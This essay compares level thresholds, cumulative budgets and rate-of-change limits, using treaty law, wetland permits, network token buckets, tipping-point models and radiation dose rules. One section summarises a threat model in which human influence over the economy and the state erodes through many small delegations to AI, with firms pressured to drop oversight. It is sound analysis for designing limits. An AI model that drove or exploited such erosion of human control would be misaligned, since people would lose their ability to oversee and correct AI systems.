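# Cumulative budgets and rate-of-change limits as alternatives to level thresholds

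## Limits on level, on total and on speed

Safety rules usually set a level threshold, which caps a quantity at any one moment or in any one act. For example, a lift has a maximum load, and a building project has a maximum area of marsh that it may fill. Level thresholds work badly against harm that builds up in small steps or comes from a change too fast for people to adjust to. Two other kinds of limit exist for these cases. A cumulative budget caps the running total of a quantity over a stated period, which may be a lifetime or for ever. Radiation protection and climate policy both use cumulative budgets. A rate-of-change limit, or speed limit for short, caps how fast a quantity may rise or fall. Grid operators apply such limits to the output of power stations. Both kinds of limit could be used to govern delegation to AI, which means giving an AI system work, the review of work, or decisions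 that people used to handle themselves.

A Canadian court case shows how individually authorised steps can add up to a harmful total. Under Treaty 8 of 1899, the Crown promised to protect the Blueberry River First Nation's way of life, based on hunting, fishing and trapping. Between 2012 and 2016, the government of British Columbia licensed more than 2,600 wells on the First Nation's traditional territory and authorised more than 2,600 kilometres of roads and about 1,500 kilometres of pipeline. Hamilton and Ettinger (2021) report in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8* that by 2018, 85% of the territory lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

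A treaty claim against any single project had almost no chance of success because, under an earlier Supreme Court of Canada ruling, taking land breached the treaty only if it left the First Nation with no meaningful right to hunt, fish or trap. No single well or road could do that. In June 2021 Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia asked instead whether all the projects together had significantly diminished the right, and found that they had. Part of the cause was administrative. In a passage that Olszynski (2023) quotes, she found that the officials who granted tenures and the officials who issued permits each believed the other group was paying more attention to cumulative effects than it was.

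The same thing can happen where no authority approves the steps. Odum (1982) points out in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* that hundreds of conversions of small tracts destroyed almost half of the coastal marsh of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, though nobody planned it. The phrase "tyranny of small decisions" comes from the economist Alfred Kahn, whose example was the passenger train service to Ithaca, New York. Most inhabitants would have preferred to keep the service, but it closed because they chose the car, the bus or the plane for individual trips.

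### Three limits on one quantity

Let x(t) be the quantity of concern at time t.

Under a level threshold, x(t) must not exceed L at any moment, or in any single act, but any number of acts just under L may pass. Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the US Army Corps of Engineers limits the loss of wetland or stream under one of its standing "nationwide permits" to half an acre. A hundred projects at 90% of that limit would destroy 45 acres, ninety times what one project may. The total loss allowed also depends on what counts as one act. For pipelines and utility lines, the Corps may authorise "separate and distant" crossings separately, and it declined to define those words. NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* objects that a pipeline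 could cross hundreds of water bodies under such a permit. As a further safeguard, nationwide permits are only for classes of activity whose individual and cumulative effects are no more than minimal, as Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Army Corps Reissues and Modifies Nationwide Permits, Adding One New Permit* (2026) explains.

A cumulative budget limits the sum of x over a period (the integral, for a continuous quantity) to B. This stops the hundred permits but allows a burst. Someone with a budget of 365 units a year may use one a day, or all of them in an afternoon. If the count restarts each January, they may use 365 units on New Year's Eve and another 365 the next morning. Because each year brings a new allowance, an annual budget also lets the total keep growing over decades.

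A rate-of-change limit caps the change in a quantity x per unit of time at r. The limit may apply to increases, decreases or both. From a baseline of x₀, x can reach x₀ + rT after a time T, so it can reach any level given enough time. For example, a limit of two percentage points a month allows a share to rise from zero to 100% in fifty months. The limit also does not restrict how long x stays high.

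None of these limits can replace another. Suppose a regulator considers a level threshold of 10 units a day, a budget of 100 units over 30 days, and a speed limit that allows use to change by at most 2 units from one day to the next. Each pattern of use below breaches exactly one of them.

| Use over 30 days | Highest day (limit 10) | Total (limit 100) | Largest daily change (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
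| 9 every day, as in the month before | 9 | **270** | 0 |
| 0, then 9 a day for a week, then 0 | 9 | 63 | **9** |
| Up from 0 to 12 in steps of 2 a day, then down again | **12** | 72 | 2 |

### Stocks, flows and the choice of quantity

A stock is an amount present at a moment, such as the water in a bath. A flow is the amount that enters or leaves the stock per unit of time, such as the water from the tap. If nothing drains away, the stock at time T equals the baseline plus everything that has flowed in since:

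S(T) = S(0) + ∫ x(t) dt, taken from 0 to T.

If a stock doesn't drain, keeping the integral of the flow into it below B is the same as keeping the stock below S(0) + B, so a budget on the flow is equivalent to a level threshold on the stock. A carbon budget, for example, limits emissions in order to limit what builds up in the atmosphere. If the stock does drain, a budget on gross additions is stricter than the threshold because it doesn't subtract what has drained away.

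The remedy in the Blueberry River case is either a cumulative budget or a speed limit, depending on the quantity it is applied to. In January 2023 the province and the First Nation agreed that oil and gas activity may disturb at most 750 hectares of new land a year, which the BC Energy Regulator divides into 200 hectares for each of two areas and 350 for the rest. The cap is a cumulative budget with a period of one year when applied to new disturbance, which is a flow. It is a speed limit when applied to the total disturbed area, which is a stock, because that total can grow by up to 7,500 hectares in a decade and continue growing after that unless restoration keeps pace. Both descriptions are correct, so a designer has to decide which quantity to measure and over what period.

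That decision largely determines what the limit allows. The agreement has no limit on oil and gas production, or on activity on land already disturbed, so a company can add wells on ground it has already cleared without using any of the budget. "It's not a cap on production, it's a cap on land disturbance," Premier David Eby said (BOE Report, 2023). The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) allows for caps by area or by length. The regulator counts new disturbance when it issues a permit, before any digging starts. An annual cap on new disturbance does nothing about land lost before the count began. Companies responded to the First Nation's 2015 lawsuit with a surge of proposals, which the province approved well before the judgment, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s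 of gas wells await Blueberry River*.

### The token bucket

Computer networks use a rule that combines a budget with a rate. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes it with an imaginary bucket that holds at most b tokens and refills at a steady r tokens per unit of time. Sending one unit of data uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the sender must wait, or the network drops the data or marks it as non-compliant. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded, so a sender can save at most b tokens, however long it has been idle.

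Over any stretch of time t, this guarantees that

use ≤ b + r·t.

Spending over a period of t days cannot exceed b + r·t, because the bucket holds at most b tokens at the start and at most r·t arrive during the period. With b = 10 and r = 1 a day, spending in any 30-day period is at most 40. A budget of 40 per calendar month is looser, since it would allow 80 units across the last day of one month and the first day of the next, while the bucket would allow at most 12.

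In the token bucket, r limits the long-run rate of use, whereas in a rate-of-change limit it restricts how sharply use may change from day to day. With cumulative use treated as a stock, the token bucket limits how fast that stock may grow, with an allowance of b for bursts. If r is zero, the rule becomes a lifetime budget of b. If r is above zero, total use can keep growing for as long as the rule is in force. The chapter also notes that a token bucket is equivalent to a leaky bucket that drains at rate r. Each act adds some fluid, and the bucket must never overflow. This is a level threshold on a stock that drains, so the combined rule keeps the link between budgets and stocks.

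Designers can add further terms, such as the peak rate p in the internet standard *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997). Leaving aside the size of single packets, use over a time t may then not exceed the smaller of p·t and b + r·t. With p = 3 a day in the example above, the saved-up tokens can no longer be used all at once. The peak rate sets the limit for the first five days, up to a total of 15 units, and the bucket sets it after that.

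The bound applies to each user separately, which raises the same problem as the hundred permits. N users who each obey the rule can together use N times as much, so a hundred of them could use 4,000 units in 30 days. The full N·b matters only if they all burst at the same moment, but a combined rate of N·r is always available to them.

AI companies already apply all of these forms of limit to their customers. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a monthly spending cap, from $500 on the Start tier to $200,000 on the Scale tier, which is a cumulative budget that resets on the first of the month. Token buckets limit requests and text per minute, and "acceleration limits" can block a customer whose usage rises sharply. The cap on how many batch requests can wait in the queue is a level threshold on a stock. The choice of quantity matters as much here as in British Columbia. For most models, input text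 read from the cache does not count towards the per-minute limit, so a customer with a limit of 2 million units of text a minute can process 10 million if 80% of it comes from the cache. Anthropic says the limits are meant to manage capacity and to prevent misuse and overspending. None of them measures how much of its own work or judgement a customer has handed over.

### Delegation to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for worrying about that quantity. The title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers to AI, with no single takeover. The paper argues that these systems serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government funded by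 taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits might become like them. Competition drives the transfer to AI, since a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose to a rival that does not. Losses of influence in one system then spread to the others. Firms that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping law and public opinion, and a state that supports displaced workers gains economic leverage over them.

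No single step in this process has to cross a threshold. A firm may hand its purchasing to AI, and a ministry the drafting of its rules. Each has a sound reason, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues trace the loss to "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts", so every model and deployment could pass its own test while the total kept rising, as it did with the wells. The argument is theoretical, and the amount delegated is at best a proxy for the harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that individually reasonable decisions could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise them. But they add that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the practical power to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of the tipping points as an open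 research question, so nobody can yet supply the L for a level threshold on total delegation. They also expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

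## Deciding which kind of limit a hazard calls for

A designer who does not know what level is dangerous may still know how the harm happens, and that is often enough to choose a kind of limit. The questions below go from the easiest case to the hardest, and each has a model small enough to work through by hand.

### Does the harm add up, or does the system recover?

Let s be the stock of harm, u the flow into it, and k the fraction of the stock that recovers per unit of time. Then

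s′ = u − k·s,

where s′ is the rate at which s changes. The stock stops changing when recovery equals inflow, so under a steady inflow it settles at u/k. If a lake receives 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year and clears a tenth of its load each year, the load settles at 100 tonnes, however long the discharge goes on. To keep the load below a ceiling C, a regulator only has to keep the flow below k·C. This is a level threshold on the flow, and nobody needs to count the total.

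If k is zero, nothing recovers and s grows by u every year, so any steady flow eventually pushes s past any ceiling. Halving the flow just doubles the time this takes. Only a budget on the total flow can keep s within the ceiling, and its size is the ceiling minus the baseline.

Most hazards lie between these cases, and the choice depends on how k compares with the period that matters. Suppose the lake clears only 1% of its load a year. The load would eventually settle at 1,000 tonnes, but after ten years it would be 95 tonnes, compared with 100 if there were no recovery. Over a decade, the designer can therefore treat the pollutant as permanent and set a budget. Radiation protection takes the same approach over a lifetime because it assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to total dose. Climate policy does so because each tonne of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same warming whenever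 it is emitted.

A budget set over a long period fails where recovery is fast, because the budget allows bursts. In a system that clears half its stock every day, an inflow of 10 units a day keeps the stock at about 20 units, but releasing a year's budget of 3,650 units at once raises it to 3,650.

The model treats k as constant, which is often wrong at the levels that matter most. Many systems have a tipping point, a level beyond which they shift abruptly into another state that is hard to leave. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that a system usually recovers from small shocks more and more slowly as it nears such a point. A regulator who measures k in a healthy lake and sets the flow at k·C will therefore allow too much as the load approaches C. Overestimating k may also delay the limit. In the model of *Uncertainty over Uncertainty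 in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023), decision makers are more reluctant to adopt an emissions policy when the pollutant disperses faster.

### Does speed itself do harm?

A change can do damage by happening too fast, even if the system could tolerate every level along the way. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-induced tipping. It happens when outside conditions move a system's resting point faster than the system can follow.

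Their simplest version has the same form as the recovery model. Suppose the resting point moves at speed r, and the system closes a fraction k of the gap between them per unit of time. The gap grows by r and shrinks by k times its size, so it settles at r/k. If the system fails once the gap reaches R, r has to stay below k·R. The gap is the stock, and r is the flow into it.

In real systems the pull back towards rest weakens with distance. To capture this, Ashwin and colleagues use the equation

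x′ = (x + λ)² − μ,

where x is the state of the system, λ is the outside condition that people are changing, and μ is a positive constant that sets how firmly the system holds. While λ stays still, there are two resting points. The one at x = −λ − √μ is stable. The one at x = −λ + √μ is unstable, and if x goes beyond it, x grows without limit. The distance between them is 2√μ for every value of λ. No value of λ is dangerous in itself, so a level threshold on λ would be no use.

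Now let λ rise at a steady rate r, and let y = x + λ, which measures the state of the system relative to the moving conditions. Since y′ = x′ + λ′,

y′ = y² − μ + r.

The system has a resting point where y² = μ − r, so one exists only if r is at most μ. When r is below this critical speed of μ, a system that starts at rest follows the change with a constant lag. When r is above it, y′ is positive everywhere, and y grows without bound if the change goes on for long enough.

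Take μ = 1, start the system at rest (y = −1), and raise λ by 10 in total.

With r = 0.9, the shift takes 11.1 units of time. The system falls behind until y is about −0.32, stays there, and returns to −1 once λ stops rising.

With r = 1.1, the shift takes 9.1 units of time and y′ = y² + 0.1, which is never less than 0.1. After about 8 units of time, y passes +1, the point of no return, and it grows without limit shortly before the shift is complete. The conditions began and ended at the same values in both runs, so a difference in speed of about a fifth determined whether the system survived.

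The size of the shift matters too. At r = 1.1, y passes +1 only when λ has risen by about 8.8. If λ had stopped after rising by 8, y would have reached about 0.5 and then fallen back to rest. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) proves a related result, that a large enough displacement of a population's habitat makes rate-induced tipping possible. A designer can therefore tolerate a short breach of a speed limit if the total shift is also capped.

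The speed limit is harder to set than the algebra suggests. An engineer might measure how fast the system recovers from small shocks (2 per unit of time when μ = 1) and multiply that by the distance to the unstable point (also 2), as in the simple version. This gives 4, four times the true critical speed, because the simple version ignores the weakening pull. The limit also needs a margin for shocks, which can lower the critical speed. If a shock has already pushed the system to y = 0.5, the critical speed drops from 1 to 0.75, and a speed of 0.9, which would otherwise be safe, destroys the system.

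Richer models also show narrow gaps between safe and fatal speeds. Ashwin and colleagues changed the reflectivity of the Earth's surface in a simple climate model, and temperature recovered when the parameter controlling the speed of the change was 0.18 a year but ran away at 0.19. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), two interacting populations keep up with a change at a rate of 0.01 but die out permanently at 0.03. Outside such models there may be no sharp boundary. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that for chaotic systems, theory gives a probability of tipping at each speed and no single critical value, though it also reports that the present climate is believed to be changing too fast for the usual recovery times of ecosystems. For a chaotic system, a regulator would have to choose an acceptable probability of tipping.

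### Can a dangerous level be passed briefly?

Slowing a change can make it more dangerous. Ashwin and colleagues sketch one case in which passing slowly through a dangerous range tips the system but passing quickly does not, and another in which only a middle range of speeds is safe.

A fast passage can be safe because a system takes time to leave its old state. If the cause goes above the threshold and comes back soon enough, the collapse never completes. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, give a condition for an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically:

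χ < 16·τ²/t².

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small shock. χ is the peak excess over the threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold down to the level at which the cause finally settles. Suppose the threshold is 4°C of warming, the final level is 1.5°C, and τ is 100 years. A 400-year overshoot may peak at up to 2.5°C above the threshold. An 800-year overshoot may peak at up to about 0.6°C above it, because doubling the time divides the permitted excess by four.

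Ritchie and colleagues tried this on a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. They assumed a threshold of 4°C. In one run, warming exceeded the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the flow collapsed from 9 million cubic metres a second to 2 million. In the other, warming exceeded the threshold by 2°C but settled within 1,150 years, and the flow recovered. Judging by peak warming alone would have made the run that collapsed look safer.

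Neither a peak limit nor a budget of "degree-years" above the threshold quite matches the formula. Under the formula, halving the excess allows only about 1.4 times as much time, whereas a degree-year budget would allow twice as much. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017) derived the underlying law for causes that change slowly in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the law holds only for shallow overshoots. For larger ones, the safe duration shrinks faster as the excess grows, at most in inverse proportion. At that extreme, the product of excess and duration is fixed, so a degree-year budget would be correct.

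When one cause threatens several systems, a single limit may not protect them all. Ritchie and colleagues compared two warming paths that both ended at 1.5°C. In their model, warming that peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle destroyed the ice cap but left the Amazon forest intact. Warming that peaked at 5°C and settled in 120 years destroyed the forest but not the ice cap. The forest responds within years, so protecting it requires a limit on peak warming. The ice cap responds over centuries and has a lower threshold, so protecting it requires a limit on the level at which warming finally settles.

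These results come from very simple models with assumed thresholds. The models treat each system separately, although a collapse in one could lower the threshold of another. They also assume that people can bring the cause back down in time, so no overshoot is permissible for a hazard that nobody knows how to reverse. Ritchie and colleagues concede that existing technology may not be able to cool the planet as fast as the high, short overshoots require. A scientist quoted in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) feared that readers would take the paper as permission to delay action for a century.

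### Does anyone know the dangerous level?

Often nobody knows where the critical level is. *Time scale of resilience loss* notes that an ecosystem's critical level is hard to estimate from data and differs between places and periods that look alike. The tipping points that Kulveit and colleagues describe for delegation to AI also have no known location. The natural response is to move slowly, but whether that helps depends on what one can observe along the way.

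*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) models a planner who raises a stock towards an unknown threshold. If catastrophe strikes as soon as the stock crosses the threshold, the chance of survival depends only on the highest level reached. For example, if the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, going from 0 to 30 carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, whether it takes one year or thirty. A rate-of-change limit postpones the catastrophe, which may be worth something, but doesn't make it less likely.

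*A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who draws down a resource with an unknown tipping point. While reserves stay above their previous minimum, the manager runs no risk of crossing the tipping point but learns nothing about where it lies. Under some conditions, a nearly optimal policy is to find the tipping point as fast as possible. But the manager in this model can carry on afterwards with a poorer resource, so the result gives little support for haste where people could not live with the catastrophe.

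The speed of the increase matters when there is a delay between crossing the threshold and the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who may have some time between the first crack and the moment the ice breaks. Their planner cannot see the crack, so a catastrophe may already be under way. Suppose that, in the example above, the catastrophe arrives ten years after the crossing on average, with the same chance each year. A planner who reaches 30 in one year and has seen nothing go wrong should put the chance that a catastrophe is coming at 29%, compared with 12% for a planner who took thirty years.

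The slow planner still faced a one-in-five chance of catastrophe on the way up. But a catastrophe during a slow rise strikes at a lower level, which means less harm if the damage grows with the stock. The absence of trouble during a slow rise is also better evidence about where the tipping point lies than its absence during a fast one. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, likewise treat survival so far as good news about the tipping point's location, but the figures above show that survival is weak evidence straight after a fast rise.

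A fast rise in the past doesn't always call for caution now. In Liski and Salanié's model, if a lower stock would reduce the damage, the planner may do best to lower it for a time and resume raising it later. If a lower stock would make little difference, the best policy is to raise it further and enjoy the benefits while they last.

The main case for a speed limit is that it gives people time to act on a warning. Du Plessis and colleagues split the response into the time needed to decide and the time needed for the action to take effect. Suppose a reliable warning appears when the quantity is still a distance D short of the threshold. At speed r, the threshold is D/r away in time, so the limit has to satisfy

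r ≤ D / (decision time + action time).

If the warning comes 6 percentage points before the threshold, the decision takes one year and the action takes two, the quantity may rise by at most 2 points a year. The designer can set this limit without knowing where the threshold is, as long as they know the distance D between the warning and the threshold. A waiting period for new AI models could serve the same purpose by adding time between steps. If no warning appears, D is zero and no rate of increase is slow enough to leave time to respond.

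Even a good warning can fail if the response takes too long to work. *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) examines the collapse of lake fisheries. Carpenter told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that warnings appear before both overfishing and the loss of woody habitat ruin a lake. Only overfishing can be stopped in time, because new trees take too long to grow. Biggs and colleagues recommend faster policy processes, which would permit a higher speed in the formula. They also want research to define critical levels for warning indicators, because a trend alone doesn't show when to act.

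Limiting the rate of change can give better warning of a collapse, but only if monitoring starts early. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, simulated 1,100 populations in each of two models, with harvesting or grazing pressure that rose at different speeds. Warning signals before a collapse were stronger when the pressure rose more slowly. But when they compared only the last 240 or so time steps before each collapse, the signals were stronger when the pressure rose faster. The advantage of slower change had come from the longer record.

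The signals themselves are unreliable. Most depend on detecting the slowing recovery described earlier, and Du Plessis and colleagues warn that this method assumes slow change and fails when the pressure rises rapidly. Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect it to work for rate-induced tipping, where the system need not become less stable. A study of data from real lakes reached the conclusion in its title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*.

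A rate-of-change limit therefore protects poorly against an unknown threshold unless it is combined with monitoring and a working means of stopping. Without these, the designer has to cap how far the quantity may go, based on what chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

### From hazard to limit

The table matches each type of hazard to a limit. Several types need two limits at once, because either one alone would still allow the harm.

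| Type of hazard | Limit | How to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on the present level, and the dangerous level is known | Level threshold | Below the dangerous level, with a margin |
| Harm builds up, but the system recovers quickly | Level threshold on the flow | Below recovery rate × ceiling |
| Harm builds up with little or no recovery in the period that matters | Cumulative budget | Ceiling minus baseline |
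| Harm builds up, and a single large dose also does damage | Cumulative budget **and** level threshold | Budget for the total, threshold for each dose |
| The system can live with any level but must keep up with the change | Speed limit | Below the critical speed, with a margin for shocks |
| Both a high level and a fast change are dangerous | Level threshold **and** speed limit | Each from its own model, then a check that the permitted speed is safe all the way to the permitted level |
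| The system survives a short time above the threshold | Level threshold on the peak **and** limit on time above the threshold | χ < 16·τ²/t², if people can reverse the cause in time |
| One cause threatens both a fast and a slow system | Level threshold on the peak **and** a lower one on the final level | Peak from the fast system, final level from the slow one |
| Dangerous level unknown, with usable warnings | Speed limit **and** a rule to stop at the warning | At most D / (decision time + action time) |
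| Dangerous level unknown, with no usable warning | Level threshold, or cumulative budget if nothing recovers | By the chance of catastrophe that people will accept |

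## Setting a lifetime total: radiation dose limits

Radiation does two kinds of harm, which call for different limits. Burns and other tissue damage appear only above a certain dose, so a level threshold below that dose prevents them. Cancer becomes more likely as the dose rises, and nobody has found a dose below which the risk is zero. Regulators therefore try to limit the sum of a worker's doses over a career.

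The unit of dose is the sievert (Sv). Dose is the energy that radiation leaves in the body, weighted by the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. One sievert is 1,000 millisieverts (mSv), and the American unit, the rem, is 10 mSv.

### From a risk to a total

The linear no-threshold model assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to dose, all the way down to zero. If β is the risk per sievert, a worker who receives doses d₁, d₂, … dₙ runs an extra risk of

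β·d₁ + β·d₂ + … + β·dₙ = β × (total dose).

Risk depends only on the total dose. A worker who receives 100 mSv in a month runs the same risk as one who receives it over thirty years, as if the recovery rate k in the earlier model were zero.

The case for a lifetime total depends heavily on the linear model, because other dose-response curves would not lead to a budget. If risk rose with the square of each dose, a single dose of 50 mSv would be twice as dangerous as two doses of 25 mSv, and the regulator would have to watch the size of each dose. If anything under 10 mSv a year were harmless, a worker could receive 9 mSv a year for 45 years, 405 mSv in all, at no risk.

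The standard value of β comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity whose advice is the basis for almost all national rules. In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, it keeps an overall figure of 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. Its more detailed estimates, which also include the harm of non-fatal cancers, are 4.1% per sievert for adult workers and 5.5% per sievert for a whole population.

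These figures come mainly from studies of survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, who received their doses almost at once. The ICRP halves the estimated risk for low doses and for doses received slowly, and calls the factor of two a broad judgement. It also advises applying the coefficients to populations and not to individuals. If 1,000 workers each received 100 mSv, about five would be expected to die of cancer as a result, in addition to the 200 or so who would die of it anyway.

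To turn β into a budget, a regulator chooses an acceptable risk R and divides:

B = R / β.

At a risk of 5% per sievert, an acceptable career risk of 5% gives a budget of 1 Sv, or about 22 mSv a year for 45 years. In its 1990 recommendations, the ICRP aimed for a working-life total of about this size.

Scientists can estimate β, but choosing R is a value judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes its choice in the proposed rule *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). When it last overhauled its limits, in 1991, it aimed to make a radiation worker's risk of dying from job-related cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. For the public, it allows only 1 mSv a year. Seventy years at that limit would raise a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, which is about 20%, by 0.35 percentage points.

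### One career under four rules

Few regulators write the lifetime total into law. The NRC considers lifetime exposure impractical to measure and describes its annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals". Four well-known rules divide the total in different ways:

- The ICRP recommends at most 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and at most 50 mSv in any one year.
- The NRC allows 50 mSv every year. It declined to adopt the ICRP's lower average in 1991, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on a lower limit.
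- The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which advises on US policy under a charter from Congress, recommended in 1993 that a worker's total should never exceed 10 mSv times the worker's age, with at most 50 mSv in any year.
- NASA has allowed astronauts a career total of 600 mSv since 2022.

The risks below are for someone who works with radiation from age 20 to 65 and always receives the maximum dose the rule permits. They assume a risk of 5% per sievert. The ICRP's coefficient for adult workers would lower each by about a fifth.

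| Rule | Most in one year (mSv) | Most in 45 years (mSv) | Extra risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 50 | 2,250 | 11.3% |
| ICRP | 50 | 900 | 4.5% |
| NCRP | 50 | 650 | 3.3% |
| NASA | No annual figure in the career limit | 600 | 3.0% |

The first three rules have the same annual maximum, but the NRC's allows a career total two and a half times the ICRP's and almost three and a half times the NCRP's, because the NRC's limit resets each January.

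The NCRP's rule works much like the token bucket with a peak rate. For someone who starts at 20, the total after n years may not exceed the smaller of 50n and 200 + 10n mSv, so they can receive 50 mSv a year for five years but only 10 mSv a year after that. Someone who starts at 40 can receive 50 mSv a year for ten years. Allowing older workers more makes some biological sense, because radiation-induced cancers take years to develop and older workers have less time left to develop them.

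NASA's earlier rule capped an astronaut's estimated risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer at 3%, measured at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Since the risk model gave higher estimates for women and for younger people, they could spend less time in space. The present dose limit is the same for everyone, and NASA derived it from the average risk estimate for a 35-year-old woman. A cap on dose is easier to administer and treats astronauts equally, but unlike a cap on risk, it doesn't reflect differences in individual risk. The drawback of capping risk is that each revision of the model changes how much dose a person may receive.

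Few workers come near these totals. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cumulative dose of about 21 mSv among nuclear workers in France, Britain and the US who had any recorded dose. That is less than 1% of what the NRC's limit would allow over 45 years.

Much of the gap comes from a second rule, that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when well below the limit. Deciding what is reasonable involves weighing costs. The NRC values each rem avoided for one person at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or $520 per mSv, so shielding that saves 20 workers 1 mSv each is worth up to $10,400. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, this amounts to about $10 million per death prevented. The NRC says many operators spend considerably more than $520 per mSv.

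### Keeping count, and running out

A limit on a worker's total dose needs a record that follows the worker. US employers must find out what dose a new worker has already received that year and subtract it from the allowance. In Britain, contractors who do monitored radiation work at other employers' sites carry a radiation passbook. France keeps a national register of workers' doses called SISERI. Lopes, Baudin and colleagues (2023) used it to assemble a group of medical workers for study, described in *Cohort profile*.

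The records are imperfect. Richardson and colleagues had to correct old readings for the type of badge, the energy of the radiation and the angle at which it struck. They left neutron doses out of the total because past measurements were too inconsistent. The method of calculating dose has also changed several times during some workers' careers. The ICRP, as quoted by the NRC, advises adding old and new figures together without recalculating the old ones. This keeps the running total usable but makes it somewhat less accurate.

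The consequences of reaching the limit depend on the rule. Under the NRC's annual limit, a worker stops radiation work until January. Under the ICRP's rule, someone who receives 50 mSv in each of two years has used the whole five-year allowance and must stay away from radiation for the other three. An astronaut who reaches 600 mSv has no allowance left for another flight.

When a worker reaches a limit, the worker can therefore lose income and the employer can lose some of its most experienced staff, which gives both a reason to under-record doses. In July 2012 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that an executive at a subcontractor had told workers at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant to cover their dosimeters with lead. A longer accounting period strengthens this incentive, because the worker waits longer for a new allowance or, under a lifetime limit, never gets one.

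Employers can also stay within the legal limits by spreading the dose over more workers, which the NRC reports some plants do during maintenance. Under the linear model, this lowers each worker's risk but not the expected number of cancers. If a repair involves a total dose of 1,000 mSv, the expected number of deaths is 0.05 whether 20 workers receive 50 mSv each or 200 workers receive 5 mSv each. The larger crew may even do more harm, because each extra worker receives some dose on the way in and out. Individual limits, like token buckets for separate users, don't cap the combined total. ALARA addresses this because it covers the number of people exposed as well as the dose to each.

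US rules contain one lifetime budget. Since 1991, they have let a worker exceed the annual limit in exceptional circumstances through a "planned special exposure". Doses from these exposures may not total more than 250 mSv over the worker's lifetime. The employer must first establish the worker's lifetime dose history and then file extra reports. The NRC has never received a report of anyone using the provision and suspects that the paperwork deters employers.

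### The evidence on low doses

The linear model is hard to test at the doses most workers receive. At a risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 10 mSv to each of 100,000 people would cause about 50 deaths. Around 20,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, and chance would typically move that number by more than 100 in either direction. Differences in smoking or diet between groups could easily hide the effect or imitate it.

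The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), whose results Richardson and colleagues report, addresses this by following a large group for a long time. It covers 309,932 people who worked in the nuclear industry for at least a year and wore radiation badges. Over an average follow-up of 35 years, 103,553 of them died, including 28,089 from solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and lymph). The study compared workers of the same country, sex, age, birth period and social class. Because cancers take time to develop, it counted only doses received at least ten years before each point in time. It estimated how the death rate changed with cumulative dose, measured in grays (Gy). For the gamma rays that make up most of the exposure, one gray is roughly one sievert.

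The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. A worker with the average dose of 21 mGy would therefore have a death rate about 1% higher than an unexposed colleague. A straight line fitted the data reasonably well, though the slope was steeper at low doses:

| Workers' cumulative dose | Rise in solid cancer death rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
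|---|---|---|
| Full range | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The study thus supports an effect at total doses below 50 mGy but cannot tell whether there is one below 20 mGy.

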